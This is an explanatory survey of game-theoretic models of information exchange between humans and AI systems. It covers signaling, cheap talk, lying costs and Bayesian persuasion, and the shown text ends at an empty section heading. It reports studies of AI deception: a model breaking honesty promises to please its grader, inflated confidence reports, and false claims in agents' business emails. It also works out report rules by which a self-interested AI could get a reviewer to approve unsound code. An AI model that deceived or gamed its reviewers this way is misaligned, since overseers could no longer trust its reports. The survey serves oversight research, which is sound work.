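# Game-theoretic models of information exchange and influence between humans and AI systems

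## Treating a conversation as a game: players, private information and beliefs

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. Part of it deals with communication between someone who knows a fact and someone who has to act on it, when the two may want different things done. Economists and philosophers built most of this theory with people in mind, such as buyers and sellers or experts and their clients. AI safety researchers have since taken it up because people who supervise an AI system often depend on its reports about its own work. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, raises the question of what increasingly strategic AI systems will choose to reveal. It identifies economic models of cheap talk (messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be checked), disclosure,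 persuasion and delegation as a likely source of useful insights.

Each of these describes an interaction game, meaning any game in which players with private information exchange messages and then act. A small example can introduce the few definitions they share.

### A code review as a game

An AI system writes a change to a program and submits it to a human reviewer, who can approve or reject it. The change is sound with probability 0.3, and only the AI system knows whether it is sound. The reviewer scores 1 for a right decision (approving a sound change or rejecting an unsound one) and 0 for a wrong one. The AI system scores 1 if she approves and 0 if she rejects, whether or not the change is sound.

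The *players* are the parties that make choices. Here the AI system is the sender, which gives information, and the reviewer is the receiver, who uses it to decide. The *state* is the fact that matters for the decision and that at least one player does not know, here whether the change is sound. A player's *type* is everything it privately knows about itself, such as its aims and abilities. An AI system that gains from approval and one that gains only from working code are two types, and a reviewer may not know which she faces. The economist John Harsanyi showed in three papers of 1967 and 1968 how to handle uncertainty about types. Chance draws each player's type at the start from probabilities that everyone knows, and a type can then be analysed like any other unknown fact.

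A *prior* is the probability a player gives to a state before hearing anything; the reviewer's prior for "sound" is 0.3. A *message* is whatever the sender transmits, such as the word "sound". A *strategy* specifies what a player will do in every situation the player might meet. For example, the AI system's strategy could be to say "sound" whatever the truth, and the reviewer's could be to approve on "sound" and otherwise reject. A *payoff* is the number a player is assumed to maximize on average, and the payoffs in this game are the scores above.

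If no message passes, the reviewer need only compare two plans. Approving everything is right three times in ten and earns her 0.3 on average, while rejecting everything earns 0.7. She therefore always rejects, and the AI system scores 0. If she could see the state herself, she would score 1 and the AI system would score 0.3. Both would do better than with no message, so the game is not one of pure conflict, even though the players' payoffs differ.

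*Bayes' rule* says how a prior should change in the light of an observation. The new probability, the posterior, is

P(sound | observation) = P(observation | sound) × P(sound) / P(observation).

Suppose the reviewer runs a test suite that passes every sound change and, by chance, one in five unsound changes. A change then passes with probability 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, and her posterior probability that a passing change is sound is 0.3 / 0.44, about 0.68. Approving is better whenever this posterior exceeds one half, so she approves changes that pass and rejects the rest, which raises her average score from 0.7 to 0.86.

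That sum is easy because a test suite has fixed error rates, but a sender's error rates are not fixed. How often the AI system calls bad code "sound" depends on how the reviewer will react, and how she should react depends on how often it does so. A *perfect Bayesian equilibrium* resolves this circularity. *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (Dassiou and Glycopantis, 2011) defines it as an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is the best available given the other's strategy and the player's own beliefs. The beliefs must also fit the strategies, so after any message that the sender's strategy produces, the receiver's belief follows from Bayes' rule. After a message that the strategy never produces, the rule would divide zero by zero, and the definition leaves the belief open. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), which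 adds a step to the standard signaling game for use in AI safety, relies on the same distinction between messages on and off the equilibrium path.

The code review has an equilibrium of this kind in which the AI system says "sound" in both states and the reviewer rejects regardless. The message is uninformative, so her belief that the code is sound stays at 0.3 and rejecting is her best choice. Bayes' rule does not determine what she should believe if the system says "unsound", because the system never sends that message in this equilibrium. The equilibrium holds if that belief is below one half. If it were 0.8, say, she would approve the code, so the AI system would gain by saying "unsound" and the equilibrium would fail. Conclusions about oversight can thus depend on how a supervisor would interpret a message she has never received. Game theorists have proposed further restrictions on such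 beliefs. The best known is the intuitive criterion, which rules out attributing an unexpected message to a type that could not have gained by sending it.

### How a signal comes to mean something

Nothing so far explains why the word "sound" means sound. The philosopher David Lewis gave an answer in *Convention* (1969). According to *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (Planer and Godfrey-Smith, 2020), he began with very simple codes, including Paul Revere's, in which one lantern meant that the British were coming by land and two meant by water. The watchers could learn the route from the lanterns because they and the person lighting them had matching habits.

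The Lewis signaling game reduces this to its smallest form. There are two equally likely states, 1 and 2. The sender sees the state and sends signal *a* or *b*. The receiver sees the signal only and chooses act 1 or act 2. Both players score 1 if the act matches the state and 0 if it does not. Each player has four strategies, and Huttegger (2007), in *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning*, gives the average payoff, the same for both players, for every pairing:

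| Sender's strategy | Act 1 on *a*, act 2 on *b* | Act 2 on *a*, act 1 on *b* | Always act 1 | Always act 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* in state 1, *b* in state 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *b* in state 1, *a* in state 2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always *a* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always *b* | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Two pairings of sender and receiver strategies earn the full payoff of 1, and Lewis called them signaling systems. The signal *a* means state 1 in the first system and state 2 in the second. Its meaning is conventional in the sense that neither system is better than the other. Each system is also a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who departs from it alone does worse. When the receiver hears *a* under the first system, its posterior probability for state 1 is (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

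The bottom right corner of the table contains four more equilibria, in which the sender sends the same signal in both states and the receiver performs the same act whatever the signal. Neither can do better by changing alone, since a sender who began to use informative signals would be ignored, and a receiver who began to listen would learn nothing. No information gets across even though the players want exactly the same thing, so shared aims make communication possible but do not guarantee it. The same problem arises in the code-review example if the AI system has the reviewer's own payoff, where both score 1 if their signalling code works but stay at 0.7 if it is ignored.

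Philosophers disagree about how players first reach a signaling system. Lewis suggested that one candidate often stands out. For example, to warn others of quicksand, one might sink a scarecrow in it up to the chest. Brian Skyrms, another philosopher, objected that the hard case is the one where nothing stands out, and Huttegger adds that a scarecrow helps only those who already see it as standing for a person. Huttegger's alternative is evolutionary. When strategies that earn more spread through a population, states with no communication are unstable, and perfect communication is the only outcome that withstands both selection and random drift. Laboratory evidence supports this for the simple game. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues found that small groups of people quickly develop shared signal meanings without explicit agreement. The theory predicts that players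 will have more difficulty reaching a signaling system when there are more than two states, or when some states are likelier than others, as in the code review.

Silence can be a signal. *Convention for One* (2026) gives the example of a man who writes "CER" on his shopping list when he needs cereal and nothing when he does not, so the blank also carries information. Similarly, if an AI system flags the bugs it finds, flagging none is also a message. What the reviewer can infer from this silence depends, as with any message, on the system's strategy.

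### People who consult an AI system before they act

The code review example has one human, but *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) offers a template for any number of humans. The game starts with a random state, drawn from a probability distribution that everyone knows. Each human may learn something about the state, and each has an AI agent that also learns something, possibly more than she does. Each human then exchanges messages with her own agent for as many rounds as she likes. The transcript of this exchange may cost her time or money. Finally, all the humans choose their actions at the same time. Each human's payoff is a value that depends on the state and everyone's actions, minus the cost of her transcript.

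The agent's payoff depends only on the transcript and the state, not on what the human does afterwards. Immorlica and colleagues argue that a deployed AI consultant typically sees only its conversation with the user, so its preferences cannot depend on anything outside that conversation. They conclude that such an agent has no incentive to persuade, because it has no stake in the human's action. The code-review example departs from the template because its AI system is rewarded when the reviewer approves. The better assumption depends on the product, since a chatbot that trainers rate on its answers resembles the template, while a coding agent that trainers reward when its changes are accepted resembles the code-review example.

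An AI agent can be useless to the person it advises even if it cannot lie and has no stake in the decision. In one of the paper's worked examples, a shopper chooses between product A, worth 0 to her, and product B, which has two features that are each present or absent with equal chance. B is worth 2 if it has both features and −1 otherwise. Without advice, she values B at 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 1 = −1/4 and buys A. The agent knows both features and may truthfully report one. Its designers reward it for perceived helpfulness, measured as the amount by which the reported fact, taken at face value, improves the shopper's expected result. Reporting that a feature is present raises the apparent value of B to 1/2 × 2 − 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, which earns the agent 1/2. Reporting that a feature is absent leaves her with A and earns the agent nothing. The agent therefore reports a present feature whenever there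 is one. A shopper who understands this learns from such a report only that at least one feature is present. Only one of the three remaining combinations has both features, so B is worth 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0 to her, the same as A, and the report does not improve her expected result.

The template also covers harm that arises between humans. A professor writes letters for students, half of them strong and half typical, and an enthusiastic letter takes him 4 units of effort. The employer gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 2 from hiring a typical one. The professor gains 10 when a strong student gets the job and 6 when a typical one does. In the informative equilibrium, every strong student and half the typical ones get enthusiastic letters, and the employer hires on such a letter with probability 2/3. If an AI agent cuts the effort to 1, the employer hires on such a letter with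 probability only 1/6, and the professor's average payoff falls from 4/3 to 1/3. He would gain by giving up the agent if he could prove it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) reaches a related result for a defender facing an attacker. Adding an informed AI system that shares the defender's aims can lower the defender's equilibrium payoff, because the attacker anticipates what the system will communicate and changes plans.

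### What distinguishes one model from another

Models of information exchange differ mainly in their answers to a few questions.

| Question | Possible answers | In the examples above |
|---|---|---|
| Can the receiver check the message? | No; or yes, though the sender may withhold it | A bare "sound" in the code review: no. The product features in Immorlica and colleagues: true by assumption, but selected |
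| Did the sender fix its rule for messages before learning the state? | No; or yes, and it cannot depart from the rule later (commitment) | No in all of them |
| Do the players' interests agree? | Fully, partly or not at all | Lewis game: fully. Code review: partly |
| How many speak, and for how many rounds? | One sender once; rival senders; a longer exchange | Lewis game and code review: one sender, once |

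Small changes in these answers can reverse a model's conclusion, so the questions are worth asking of any claim that game theory supports some oversight procedure. A model can also combine several answers. In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), the human and the AI system each know something the other does not, and they interact over many rounds. In each round the AI system either acts or asks, and when it asks, the human either trusts it or steps in. Both then use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs from what has become public. The choice to ask conveys information even if neither side sends a message.

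Many of the "alignment games" in the machine-learning literature compare outputs and involve no exchange of information between players who know different things. In much of the work surveyed in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two versions of a language model compete to produce the output that human raters prefer.

### Whether an AI system has payoffs at all

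The calculations above simply assigned the AI system a payoff. *AI Plays?* (2025), a paper on the foundations of game theory, raises the question of what an AI system's payoff function is and leaves it to future philosophical discussion. Two answers are in use.

The literal reading is based on how AI systems are trained. Reinforcement learning scores a system's outputs and adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score, or reward, looks just like a payoff. On this reading, if reviewers' approvals supplied the reward, the AI system in the code review is a player that seeks approval. *Reward is not the optimization target* makes the standard objection that the training algorithm uses reward to change the system, but the resulting system need not represent reward or choose anything for its sake. The essay's test for reward-seeking is whether an agent would reliably choose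 the reward without the task over the task without the reward. Its argument covers one common family of training algorithms (model-free policy-gradient methods), and critics reply that even these can produce a system that plans for reward.

Whether reward is a language model's payoff can be tested by experiment. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's language model o3 from a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot further on invented documents. One set of documents said that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other set said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty. A late snapshot broke the promise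 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot the figures were 40% and 24%, so beliefs about the grader came to matter more as training went on. The researchers warn that the tendency varies with the kind of task, so the result supports treating reward as the payoff for some systems in some settings, but not for language models in general.

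The as-if reading assumes less. If an agent can rank any two options and its rankings are not circular, one can describe it as maximising some number, whatever goes on inside. Immorlica and colleagues base their template on this reading, assuming that training leaves an AI system acting as though it maximised implicit preferences. But a language model's architecture does not guarantee consistent choices, so *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) treats the axioms of consistent choice as restrictions to test. One such restriction is that a choice should not change when the options merely swap labels.

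The evidence that language models have coherent preferences is mixed. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) recounts the main supporting result, a 2025 finding that a utility function fits the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found significant incoherence in even the most capable models they examined and no sign that greater capability removes it, though models with time to reason did better.

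Even when a language model's choices are coherent, the preferences fitted to them may not work as incentives. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, had seven language models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as lives saved in different countries, and fitted a ranking of outcomes for each model. The rankings predicted 94% of choices not used in the fitting. The experimenters then set writing tasks as a competition and promised the models that a sponsor would fund either a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome if their entry won. Blind judges (themselves language models) preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement.

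A payoff measured in one setting may therefore predict nothing in the next. This seriously limits models of interaction games but probably doesn't make them useless, because each model requires payoffs only for the exchange it describes. In a model of code review, "the AI system scores 1 for approval" predicts that if different reports start to get approval, the system's reports should change to match. An experimenter can test that directly, much as Højmark and colleagues did with graders, without settling whether the system wants anything.

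AISI points out a further complication, on which economics offers little guidance. Most economic models treat the sender's payoffs as fixed, but developers can retrain an AI system in response to what it did before. A report that wins approval may therefore change the payoffs of the system that sends later reports, and a system with information about its own training may take this into account when choosing what to report.

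## Free messages that cannot be checked

In the code review, the word "sound" had no effect on a reviewer who rejected everything. *Strategic Information Transmission*, by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), analyzes a milder conflict, in which the sender wants nearly what the receiver wants, and works out how much information cheap talk can convey. Because these messages are free and cannot be checked, lying carries no penalty, and the sender has a reason to be truthful only if being understood serves the sender's own interests.

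### Why the sender can report only intervals

Suppose a job needs an amount ω of computing time, where ω is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. An AI system knows ω, but the operator who allots the time does not. If she allots *a*, her loss is (*a* − ω)² and the AI system's loss is (*a* − ω − *b*)², so the system's loss is smallest when she allots *b* more than the job needs. Both players know *b*.

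Exact reports cannot be an equilibrium. Suppose *b* is 0.1. A system whose job needs 0.5 would report 0.6 if the operator believed every report, and 0.7 if she subtracted 0.1 from each one. Whatever fixed discount she applies, the system gains by adding the same amount to its report.

Vaguer messages can still be credible. Suppose two messages lead the operator to allot *a*₁ and a larger amount *a*₂. The system prefers *a*₂ exactly when its ideal, ω + *b*, is above their midpoint. If it prefers *a*₂ at one state, it also does so at every higher state, so the states that lead to each allotment form an unbroken interval. The system is indifferent at the state *t* where *t* + *b* = (*a*₁ + *a*₂)/2. It sends the lower message only at states up to *t*, so *a*₁ is at most *t*, and the two allotments must differ by at least 2*b*. Only a finite number of allotments therefore fit on the scale.

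The indifference condition also fixes where the cuts fall. An operator who knows only that the state lies in some interval does best to allot its midpoint. Putting midpoints into the condition gives

length of next interval = length of this interval + 4*b*.

If the first interval has length ℓ, then *N* intervals fill the scale when *N*ℓ + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1. Since ℓ must be positive, *N* intervals are possible only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1.

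For *b* = 0.1, the left side is 0.4 with two intervals and 1.2 with three, so at most two intervals are possible. The first has length (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3. The system reports "small" below 0.3 and "large" above it, and the operator allots 0.15 or 0.65 respectively. At the cut, the system prefers 0.4, which is halfway between the two allotments, so it is indifferent between them. An interval of length ℓ adds ℓ³/12 to the operator's expected loss, so the total is (0.027 + 0.343)/12, or about 0.031.

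| Bias *b* | Most intervals | Cuts | Operator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | none | 0.083 |

The intervals widen in the direction of the sender's bias. With *b* = 0.02, the lowest report narrows the need to an interval of width 0.04 and the highest to one of width 0.36, so a claim against the sender's interest is more precise.

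This vagueness hurts the sender too. Its expected loss is the operator's plus *b*², or about 0.041 for *b* = 0.1. If it reported exactly and the operator believed it, its loss would be only 0.01. The sender would do better on average if it could commit to telling the truth, but cheap talk gives it no way to commit.

Crawford and Sobel proved that messages take this interval form for a much wider class of payoffs and priors. Kono and Kandori (2021) showed in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* that part of the proof was wrong, but the theorem now has a correct proof.

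### A sender that wants approval whatever the truth

In the code review, the AI system wants approval in both states. If two messages led to different chances of approval, it would always send the one with the better chance, so every message it sends must lead to the same chance. The reviewer approves only if her posterior for "sound" is at least one half. Her posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so at least one message leaves her below one half and has no chance of approval. The chance is therefore zero for every message. She might still learn something, for instance if one message left her at 0.4 and another at 0.2, but nothing that would change her decision, so her score stays at 0.7.

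*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves a parallel result for a game in which every type of sender, well-meaning or not, wants the receiver to cooperate. Messages convey no information that affects the receiver's action, whether the players exchange them once or any finite number of times.

A sender who cannot credibly praise anything may still be able to rank things credibly, an idea associated with Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010). *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) cites them for the general study of games in which the sender's preferences do not depend on the state, which it calls "transparent".

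Suppose the AI system submits two changes, each sound with probability 0.3 independently of the other, and scores 1 for each approval. It names the better change, or picks one at random if they are equally good. The named change is sound unless both are unsound, so it is sound with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, just enough for the reviewer to approve it. The other is sound only if both are, which has probability 0.3² = 0.09, so she rejects it. The system gets one approval whichever change it names, so it has no reason to name the worse one. Her score per change rises only from 0.70 without the message to 0.71 with it, but with three changes the best is sound with probability 0.66 and her score reaches 0.80.

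This scheme works only if the AI system values all the approvals equally or the reviewer knows how its valuations differ. A system that secretly wants one particular change merged will name that one even if it isn't the best. Still, asking "which of these is best?" limits the form of the system's message, so the example is relevant to a question in AISI's agenda, which is whether such limits could increase the information that it is in a deceptive system's interest to send.

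### Senders who dislike lying

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) keeps Crawford and Sobel's game but lowers the sender's payoff for false claims. In its main example, a sender who observes *t* and claims *x* loses *k*(*x* − *t*)², where *k* sets the strength of the penalty. The loss might come from random audits, the work of falsifying figures or an aversion to lying. One can read the game as a model of honesty training, with *k* as the strength of the aversion that training has produced.

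Kartik found that the sender almost always exaggerates, however large *k* is. Each low type makes a different claim, so the receiver can infer the truth from it. High types reach the top of the scale, so they all make the highest claim. When *b* = 0.25, cheap talk conveys nothing. With the same *b* and *k* = 1, Kartik's equations give a dividing line between low and high types of about 0.66. A sender at 0.5 claims about 0.74, and the receiver correctly infers 0.5. Her expected loss is about 0.003, compared with 0.083 under cheap talk.

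A sender in this equilibrium cannot stop exaggerating without being misunderstood, because a receiver who expects inflated claims would take a truthful report of 0.5 to mean something lower. If the model is read as describing honesty training, a partly trained system's statements can therefore be informative without being literally true, provided the receiver knows *b* and *k* well enough to correct for the exaggeration.

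The gain is less dependable when only two messages are possible. Suppose the AI system in the code review incurs a penalty *c* for calling an unsound change "sound". If *c* is above 1, the value of an approval, the system tells the truth and the reviewer scores 1. If *c* is 0.9, always telling the truth is not an equilibrium, because the reviewer would believe the system and it would then gain by lying. Instead, it lies about three in seven unsound changes, which leaves her posterior after "sound" at one half, and she approves 90% of the changes it calls "sound". Her average score is still 0.7, so in this game honesty training that leaves *c* just below the threshold does not help her.

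In Kartik's model, the penalty for lying also depends only on what a message literally claims. Training that penalises false sentences may not penalise vagueness or silence. When Kartik extends the model to allow vagueness and silence without penalty, the same outcome is still an equilibrium if the receiver treats silence as the worst possible news.

### How far the results depend on their premises

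The operator can interpret "large" correctly only because she knows *b*. Supervisors of AI systems rarely know it. Minozzi and Woon (2016) ran a laboratory game in which two senders each had private information about their own preferences. The senders consistently exaggerated, increasingly so over time, and communication broke down. Rivalry between the senders may have contributed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of unknown bias.

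The players also need a common prior. An operator who expects mostly small jobs might allot 0.55 instead of 0.65 after hearing "large". A system that foresees this moves its cut from 0.3 to 0.25, and the operator will misread the message without realising that the cut has moved. The ranking scheme for two code changes is even more sensitive to the prior. If the reviewer's prior is 0.29 instead of 0.3, her posterior for the named change drops to 0.496 and she rejects it.

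When a game is repeated, the receiver can threaten to stop listening if the sender lies. But carrying out the threat would hurt them both, so both would be tempted to forgive the lie and start afresh. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* allows only threats that withstand this temptation. Under that restriction, the degree of conflict between the players' interests again affects what they do, as it does in a single round.

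Receivers may not reason strategically. Kartik shows that if a receiver is credulous with probability *q*, the sender behaves as though it faced a lying cost of strength *q*/(1 − *q*). The claim that minimises this cost is ω + *b*, the true state plus the sender's bias, rather than the truth, because a credulous receiver who hears it does exactly what the sender wants. This harms credulous receivers, but sceptical ones can subtract the bias.

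The interval rule gives only the largest possible number of intervals. Every smaller number is also an equilibrium, down to a single interval that conveys no information, which game theorists call babbling. *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) points out that the intuitive criterion, the usual restriction on beliefs about unexpected messages, rules out nothing in cheap-talk games. An alternative by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, called No Incentive to Separate, requires that a sender at the lowest state not prefer to reveal its state. With *b* = 0.1, a sender at 0 wants 0.1. Babbling fails the test because it gives this sender 0.5, and the sender would rather reveal its state and get 0. The two-interval equilibrium passes because it gives the sender 0.15. The criterion picks out the most informative equilibrium only under certain conditions, and it cannot make players coordinate on that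 equilibrium.

### What people do

*Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports the best-known laboratory test. The design and figures used here come from the 2003 working paper, *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*. Students, mostly UCLA undergraduates, played in pairs, and no two were paired more than once. The sender saw a number drawn from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and sent a message about it, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver's ideal action was the number itself, and the sender's was the number plus *d*. Both players knew *d*. Predictions are for the most informative equilibrium.

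| *d* | Correlation of state and message (predicted / observed) | Correlation of state and action (predicted / observed) | Receiver's average points (predicted / observed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 / 0.39 | 0.00 / 0.21 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

Senders revealed less as interests diverged, as the theory predicts, but except at the smallest bias they revealed more than any equilibrium allows. The extra information did not help the receivers, because they trusted the messages too much. At *d* = 4, receivers would have earned more on average by ignoring every message and choosing 5, while senders earned 36.9 points against a predicted 29.5. Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds.

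One explanation is a dislike of lying, and Kartik cites the experiment as consistent with his theory. Cai and Wang instead sorted about three quarters of their subjects into levels of sophistication. The simplest senders tell the truth, and the simplest receivers believe what they are told. Slightly more sophisticated senders expect to be believed, so they name the action they want the receiver to take. *Preferences vs. strategic thinking* (Lafky, Lai and Lim, 2022) describes an experiment designed to separate the two explanations. The vast majority of truthful reports were also the best response given what the sender believed, which favours strategic thinking over a dislike of lying as the main cause of truthful reporting.

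Other experiments have conflicting findings on how much receivers trust messages. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) reviews some in which receivers trust biased senders too much and others in which they give messages too little weight. Most such experiments restrict senders to numbers, as *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* notes, so they provide little evidence about free conversation.

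### What language models do

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the sender in the same game as the computing-time example. Each time, the model saw the state, the bias and both payoff rules, then sent one short message. They tested five levels of bias from 0 to 0.12, logged 39,569 messages, and fitted a statistical model to act as the receiver and estimate the state from the messages.

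The language models typically announced the state plus the bias, and did not report intervals. At *b* = 0.01, 99.5% of reports lay within 0.002 of ω + *b*. Because the receiver could subtract the bias, the messages carried far more information than they would in any equilibrium. On a scale where 1 is full revelation, they scored 0.82 at *b* = 0.12, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. Telling the language models to be honest, or to maximise their own payoff, made almost no difference.

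Hasani Balyani and colleagues then told each language model how many intervals the equilibrium has. Four of the eight were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. These named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of messages, and the other four practically never did. So some of the models could produce the strategic answer but did not do so unprompted. They also had no incentive to, because the receiver was already fitted to their messages. Revealing everything therefore gave the sender a loss of only *b*², less than its loss would have been in the equilibrium. The researchers therefore warn that the study does not show what these models would do where vagueness benefits the sender.

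Calling this behaviour honest would also be too generous. The message is the state plus the bias, which is what Cai and Wang's slightly sophisticated sender reports, and it is the sender's best message to a receiver who believes it. A user who took the number at face value would be wrong by the full bias every time.

Language models also make plainly false statements in free text. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), language-model agents working for separate principals did business by email over long periods, in a setup not designed to provoke deception. An automatic classifier labeled 12.6% of 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims. Agents sent more such emails when their stock ran low and after receiving one. More capable models were no more or less likely to send them. The study covers one competitive setting, and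 a single annotator validated the classifier.

### Trusting an AI system's report on itself

A supervisor is usually unsure whether a system's reports depend on what it gains from them. Suppose that in the code review example, a share *h* of AI systems report truthfully and the rest always say "sound". The reviewer can then believe every report of "unsound". After a report of "sound", her posterior probability that the change is sound is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7(1 − *h*)), which exceeds one half only if *h* is above 4/7. At *h* = 0.8 it is about 0.68, so the report is as informative as the earlier test suite that passes one unsound change in five.

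A user might hope to learn from experience which kind of AI system she has. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) analyses this for reports of confidence. The system learns whether its chance of success at a task is high or low and reports "high" or "low". The user then does the task herself or pays a fee to delegate it, and she sees how well the system performs only if she delegates. The system may be honest or interested only in fees, and it may be more or less able. In the two-round game, there is no equilibrium in which a fee-seeking system reports honestly. If the user expected every system to be honest, she would blame a failure after a "high" report on bad luck, so a false "high" would not harm the system's reputation for honesty.

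Arghal and colleagues then gave a language model the system's role and told it its true chance of success. The language model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that its reporting destroys 68% of what the user could have gained from delegation. Of that loss, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, which no user could recover however well she understood the system's incentives. The distortion persisted on real tasks, where the language model had to estimate its own accuracy.

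In the study by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, by contrast, exaggeration left nearly all the information intact. The scale probably explains part of the difference. A sender that adds 0.1 to a number can do so at almost every state without giving two states the same report, whereas a sender limited to "high" and "low" can exaggerate only by making bad cases look like good ones. This suggests asking an AI system for a figure or a ranking instead of a verdict, and comparing its figures with known outcomes to estimate the inflation. The correction holds only while the system's incentives stay the same, and the supervisor will learn least from figures at the top of the scale, where a system that benefits from approval has the strongest incentive to rate its work.

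## Deciding in advance what to reveal

Under cheap talk, an AI system that wants approval in every case gets none, because the reviewer knows it would call any change "sound". It would do better if it could bind itself to report some of its failures. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) analysed a sender that chooses a rule for what to reveal and commits to it before learning the state. The receiver knows the rule, understands that the sender chose it for its own benefit, and reasons by Bayes' rule.

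In the model described in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019), the sender first picks a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state, and the receiver sees the rule. The state is then drawn at random, the rule produces a message, and the receiver reads it and acts. In cheap talk, the sender picks the message after learning the state, and the receiver has to infer the sender's rule. Commitment also prevents babbling, because the announced rule determines what each message means.

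### The code review with a binding rule

Suppose the AI system commits to reporting "sound" for every sound change and for a random 3 in 7 unsound ones. It then reports "sound" with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and after that report the reviewer's posterior probability that the change is sound is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. Approving and rejecting are equally good for her at that point. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the sender's favour, so she approves. This assumption matters little, because if the system reported slightly fewer unsound changes as "sound", her posterior would be just above one half and she would prefer to approve. When the system reports "unsound", she is certain that the change is unsound and rejects it.

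| Rule | AI system's average payoff | Reviewer's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always say "sound" | 0 | 0.7 |
| Report the truth | 0.3 | 1 |
| Say "sound" for all sound changes and 3 in 7 unsound ones | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The reviewer approves 60% of changes even though she knows that only 30% are sound. She is right about the 30% that are sound and the 40% she rejects, so she scores 0.7, the same score she would get without reading the reports. Kamenica and Gentzkow use the same numbers for a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run, must report its result, and wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty.

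The rule works only if the system cannot break it. When the system knows a change is unsound, it would rather say "sound", but the rule requires it to say "unsound" four times in seven.

The system never calls a sound change "unsound", because that would lose an approval. It calls unsound changes "sound" just often enough to leave the reviewer indifferent between approving and rejecting when she sees a "sound" report. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that optimal rules have both properties under fairly general conditions. The reviewer can therefore fully trust an "unsound" report, but a "sound" report gives her only just enough reason to approve.

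### The best rule for any payoffs

As in cheap talk, the receiver's posteriors must average to her prior, here 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. With commitment this is the only restriction, since for any set of posteriors that averages to the prior there is a rule that produces it. The sender can therefore choose among sets of posteriors instead of among rules. If *v*(μ) is the sender's expected payoff when the receiver holds belief μ and acts on it, and μ₀ is the prior, the best the sender can achieve is

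*V*(μ₀) = max E[*v*(μ)], subject to E[μ] = μ₀.

One can find *V* by drawing the graph of *v* and stretching a string over the top. The string traces the concave closure of *v*, the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never passes below the graph. The string's height at the prior is the sender's best payoff. In the code review, *v* is 0 for beliefs below one half and 1 from there on, so the string rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of one half, then runs flat. At a belief of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

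The shape of *v* determines how much a self-interested sender reveals. Suppose the reviewer states her confidence that a change is sound, and the AI system's payoff is the square of that number. The system gets 0.3² = 0.09 if it reveals nothing and 0.3 on average if it reveals everything, so it reveals everything. If its payoff is the square root instead, it gets about 0.55 if it reveals nothing and still averages 0.3 if it reveals everything, so it reveals nothing. Both payoffs increase with her confidence, so how a developer converts a reviewer's confidence into reward could matter as much as whether high confidence is rewarded at all.

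Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender with full commitment gains at least as much as it could in any other communication game with the same payoffs. So whether or not an AI system can commit, no pattern of reports can get a Bayesian reviewer with this prior and these payoffs to approve more than 60% of changes.

### When the reviewer commits first

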